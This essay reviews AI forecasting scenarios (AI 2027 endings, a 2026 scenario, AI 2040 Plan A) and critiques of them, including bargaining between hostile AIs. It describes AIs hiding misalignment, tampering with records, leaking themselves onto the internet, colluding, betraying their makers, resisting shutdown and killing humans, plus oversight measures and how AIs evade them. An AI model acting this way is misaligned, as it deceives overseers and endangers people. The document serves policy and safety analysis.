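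Consensus-1 is a compromise between the goals of two misaligned AIs, though people think they have secured a lasting peace. In 2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons. The treaty keeps the peace between the two countries and between the two AIs, and it stops any later AI from challenging them. It fails only between humans and AIs, and its effective enforcement makes that failure worse because no independent AI is left to help the humans.

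In the slowdown ending, a committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share thoughts, question the copies separately and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut Agent-4 down and train Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Christiano's assumption cannot hold with a gap that large. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

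The United States recovers because the president effectively closes the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then has five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028, OpenBrain's newest AI speeds up research 200-fold, while DeepCent's speeds it up 150-fold. DeepCent suspects that its AI is misaligned, but it can't slow down without falling further behind, so it chooses a quick alignment method that doesn't work.

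That summer the American AI offers the Chinese one a share of deep space if it will betray its makers. The Chinese AI accepts, and the two design a Consensus-1 that actually enforces the treaty. Around 2030 China's AI helps overthrow the Chinese government in a bloodless coup.

This ending depends on researchers producing an aligned AI within about three months. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, said in a podcast interview that the work would probably take more than a year, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its misalignment until it was too late to fix (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

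OpenBrain starts only a month ahead of two American rivals, which merge into Elaris Labs. OpenBrain's AI, Agent-4, expects humans to discover its disloyalty, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and forms an alliance with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. The American government has Agent-4 and Elaris's AI, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3's assessment of Agent-4 is correct, but Agent-4 has tampered with its own records and casts doubt on Elara-3, so the experts find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway.

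Agent-4 then leaks itself onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination, and more than a dozen accept. The United States offers other countries a share of its computing power if they allow inspections. In December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further American progress. The United States retaliates against Iran but does not escalate further. Without the world war they need for a takeover, the hostile AIs offer Elara-3 a deal instead.

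### Why a hostile AI might take a sure share

The hostile AIs in this scenario estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount should therefore prefer any guaranteed share above 10% to fighting. The hostile AIs also know their chance will shrink as the United States uses its extra computing power to improve Elara-3, so they would gain nothing by waiting.

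In the scenario, the weaker side gets 75% of space because Elara-3 wants to prevent the deaths a war would cause and, like the people it serves, dislikes risk. Suppose humans value keeping Earth at 90 and owning all of space at 10. Keeping Earth and a quarter of space is then worth 92.5 to them, while a war they had a 90% chance of winning would be worth at most 90, even without counting the deaths. But people with these values would accept almost any share of space, and a hostile AI that knew this could demand nearly all of it.

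A government that valued space in proportion to its size would value the settlement at about 25 and go to war. Some hostile AIs would also go to war. For example, an AI that wanted to ensure nobody could ever switch it off would gain little from owning 75% of space while a stronger AI guarded the rest.

Humans are included in these negotiations only because an AI on their side has something to offer or withhold. In the race ending, the two misaligned AIs can give each other everything they need, so they have no reason to include anyone else. Trade or legal rights would not have helped, because humans no longer have anything the AIs want.

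### Whether unequal AIs could trust each other

In a response to *AI 2027*, Gatlen doubts that two AIs of very different ability could make such a deal. Even a few months' lead might make one far more intelligent than the other. The weaker AI could not tell whether the stronger was building an honest successor or a trap. They would also have to combine their values, which may be spread through everything they have learned, before humans noticed or another AI overtook them. Gatlen guesses there is a 90% chance that extracting one AI's values accurately enough to transplant them would take more than a year.

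Gatlen considers a simpler bargain, with these illustrative chances:

| | They fight | They agree to a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| The stronger AI takes control | 40% | 80% |
| The weaker AI takes control | 10% | 20% |
| Both are destroyed | 50% | 0% |

The lottery doubles each side's chances, but someone would have to delete the loser, and no third party could force the stronger AI to accept losing. The weaker AI should therefore agree only if it thinks the stronger one is more likely than not to accept a loss.

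Gatlen also applies the problem of later AIs to hostile ones. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 within about a month, although it may be no better able than humans to make sure its successor shares its goals. An AI in that position might secretly delay building its replacement. This could give humans extra time, though a rival's progress would pressure the AI to go ahead.

The 2026 scenario answers part of this objection. At first, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally stay loyal because neither can seize power alone. When they make peace with Elara-3, the parties begin with checks that don't require anyone to trust another AI. To stop anyone from training a new model, they shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Inspectors can see whether the cables are cut, however clever the AIs are.

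These measures are too expensive to last, so the AIs spend a year preparing to hand enforcement over to Consensus-1. Gatlen's objection applies here too, because each AI has to be sure that Consensus-1 will honour the agreement decades later, when it starts dividing up space. Even in the story, the AIs are not entirely confident that it will. The scenario's lead author says the deal could equally well have collapsed into world war, and he let it hold largely because that branch was easier to model.

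### Who speaks for the humans

Very few people agree to any of these bargains. In the slowdown ending, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the American AI, and some of them fantasise about using it to take over the world. In the 2026 scenario, the White House approves the division of space, and other governments know only about an arms control treaty. Elara-3 is friendly to the United States and its allies, and the leaders of Russia and China sign a treaty that will eventually remove them from power.

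These deals depend on secrecy, which also makes them fragile. If China's government learned the real terms before the new chips were ready, it would have good reason to withdraw. A friendly AI might refuse to deceive people on this scale, but then it would need terms that the governments it planned to betray would knowingly accept.

### Many obedient AIs under rival humans

Suppose every AI is controllable and none is hostile. In 2024 the AI safety writer Seth Herd argued that humanity could still destroy itself:

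1. The first advanced AIs will probably follow orders, because that is easier to build than an AI with good values, and because the people in charge like power.
2. If AI improves gradually, the first of these AIs will not be strong enough for a clean pivotal act, or its owners will not dare to try one.
3. More and more people will therefore control AIs that can improve themselves.
4. Eventually one of them will tell an AI to hide, grow stronger and attack. Whoever attacks first will probably win, so everybody has a reason not to wait.

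The risk of war depends heavily on how many people are in control. If each had a 0.5% chance per year of ordering an attack, five of them would have a 22% chance of starting a war within ten years, and fifty would have a 92% chance. Herd therefore thought that a handful of governments might keep the peace for a while, as the nine nuclear powers have so far.

A reader replied that steps 2 and 4 conflict. To win, the first attack must stop everyone else from building a rival AI, which makes it a pivotal act. If pivotal acts are too difficult, the attacker cannot prevent new rivals and has much less to gain by attacking.

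This is a good objection to the claim that the first attacker wins permanently, but a weaker argument that nobody will attack. When an attack is possible but very bloody, responsible leaders can put it off while the least responsible one goes ahead. An attacker might also wrongly expect to win. Other readers doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biology, and one pointed out that every leader would have a superhuman adviser who could warn that an attack would end in disaster. The warning would help only if the adviser expected the attack to fail.

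Herd found no fully convincing solution in the replies. He was left hoping that leaders would see the danger when they first talked to a superhuman AI and then declare a global moratorium.

### Plan A: making the deal before the AIs can

The AI Futures Project wants governments to act sooner. In July 2026, it published *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

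Kokotajlo's main reasons for Plan A are that alignment will probably take years and that a fast race would leave a few people in control of enormous power. Plan A also gives humans something easier to verify, because they mostly have to count chips and check what the chips are doing. In the earlier scenarios, they have to trust one AI's account of another AI's goals.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, one of the *AI 2027* authors, describes the main steps:

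1. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and power use. The Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to data centres that both countries can inspect, using monitoring equipment that would take one or two years to develop.
4. They raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same pace, then pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts.
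5. Large numbers of these AIs work on alignment under close guard. If any escape, humans are prepared to trade with them.
6. Once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence comes after that.

Companies would also have to publish their research. Kokotajlo told Axios in *First look* (2026) that they should be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. Openness would also let other companies catch up, which the Project wants because it would prevent a monopoly.

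Alexander gives three reasons why the plan doesn't last longer. The agreement might collapse, as other arms control treaties have. China or the United States might use the missing 1.5% of chips for a secret program, though the Project thinks it would need more than ten years to become decisive. And better technology would eventually let people train a dangerous AI on equipment too small to find.

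The plan puts the chance of it or something similar happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo thinks that even if this happened, there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, but he considers every alternative worse. The scenario's presidential candidates debate some of these alternatives. According to SmarterX, a Plan B would have an American-led coalition fight China, similar to a harsher version of Amodei's entente, and a Plan C would "burn the lead", as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending.

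### What critics say about Plan A

Plan A limits what companies may do with their chips but lets them keep building more. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Total computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the Project's own estimate, every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, so if the deal broke down late, nobody would have time to respond.

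The plan guards against this through *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States puts its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other keeps sending permission. This resembles the sabotage threat in *Superintelligence Strategy*, except that both sides deliberately make themselves vulnerable.

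Davidson's best objection is that the threat may not be believable. The fear of retaliation that stops a country from striking first under nuclear deterrence would here stop it from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. If the United States cheated in 2040, China would have more than half as much computing power as the United States before the punishment, but only a tenth as much afterwards, when both had to rely on chips in storage. China would also lose most of its new factories and robots. Davidson suggests letting reliable AIs carry out the punishment without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but it would also let AIs start an attack before anyone had finished aligning them.

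Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this went badly, governments could add chips later, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips that the economy had come to rely on. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily, and improving AI with more chips may be safer because developers can then use large models whose reasoning people can read. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which supports the plan, accepts that limiting computing power could address Davidson's concern and would be easier to enforce.

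*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) objects that the plan has elaborate rules for destroying data centres but almost none for settling disputes. In one episode, Chinese regulators approve a new training method that American regulators consider dangerous, and the two presidents shout and threaten each other until they agree to ban it. Few governments would give a rival the power to destroy much of their economy without knowing how the two would resolve such a dispute. A government could also use the threat of destruction for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips.

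The same critic doubts that China would see a need for the deal. Alexander expects China to welcome an enforced tie because it is losing the AI race. But China is ahead in batteries, robots, electricity and much else, and its leaders may not think that being eight months behind will ruin them. The critic also fears that monitored data centres would let governments read nearly everything people do with AI.

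A member of the Plan A team replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and that the plan would still work if far more AI use were private. On China, the team member said that whichever country is falling behind will have more reason to want a deal. This is true but not enough, because both countries have to want a deal at the same time, and only a shared fear of losing control would give them both a reason. A wide American lead gives China a reason to sign but makes Washington more reluctant, while a narrow lead does the opposite.

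Semafor said the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed. The Project wrote it that way on purpose, giving America good judgement and letting other countries act in their own interests. Kokotajlo has since suggested an easier way to begin, in which the United States regulates its own companies first and then invites China to match it. Chinese developers build heavily on American advances, so slower American progress would slow China even before it agreed to anything.
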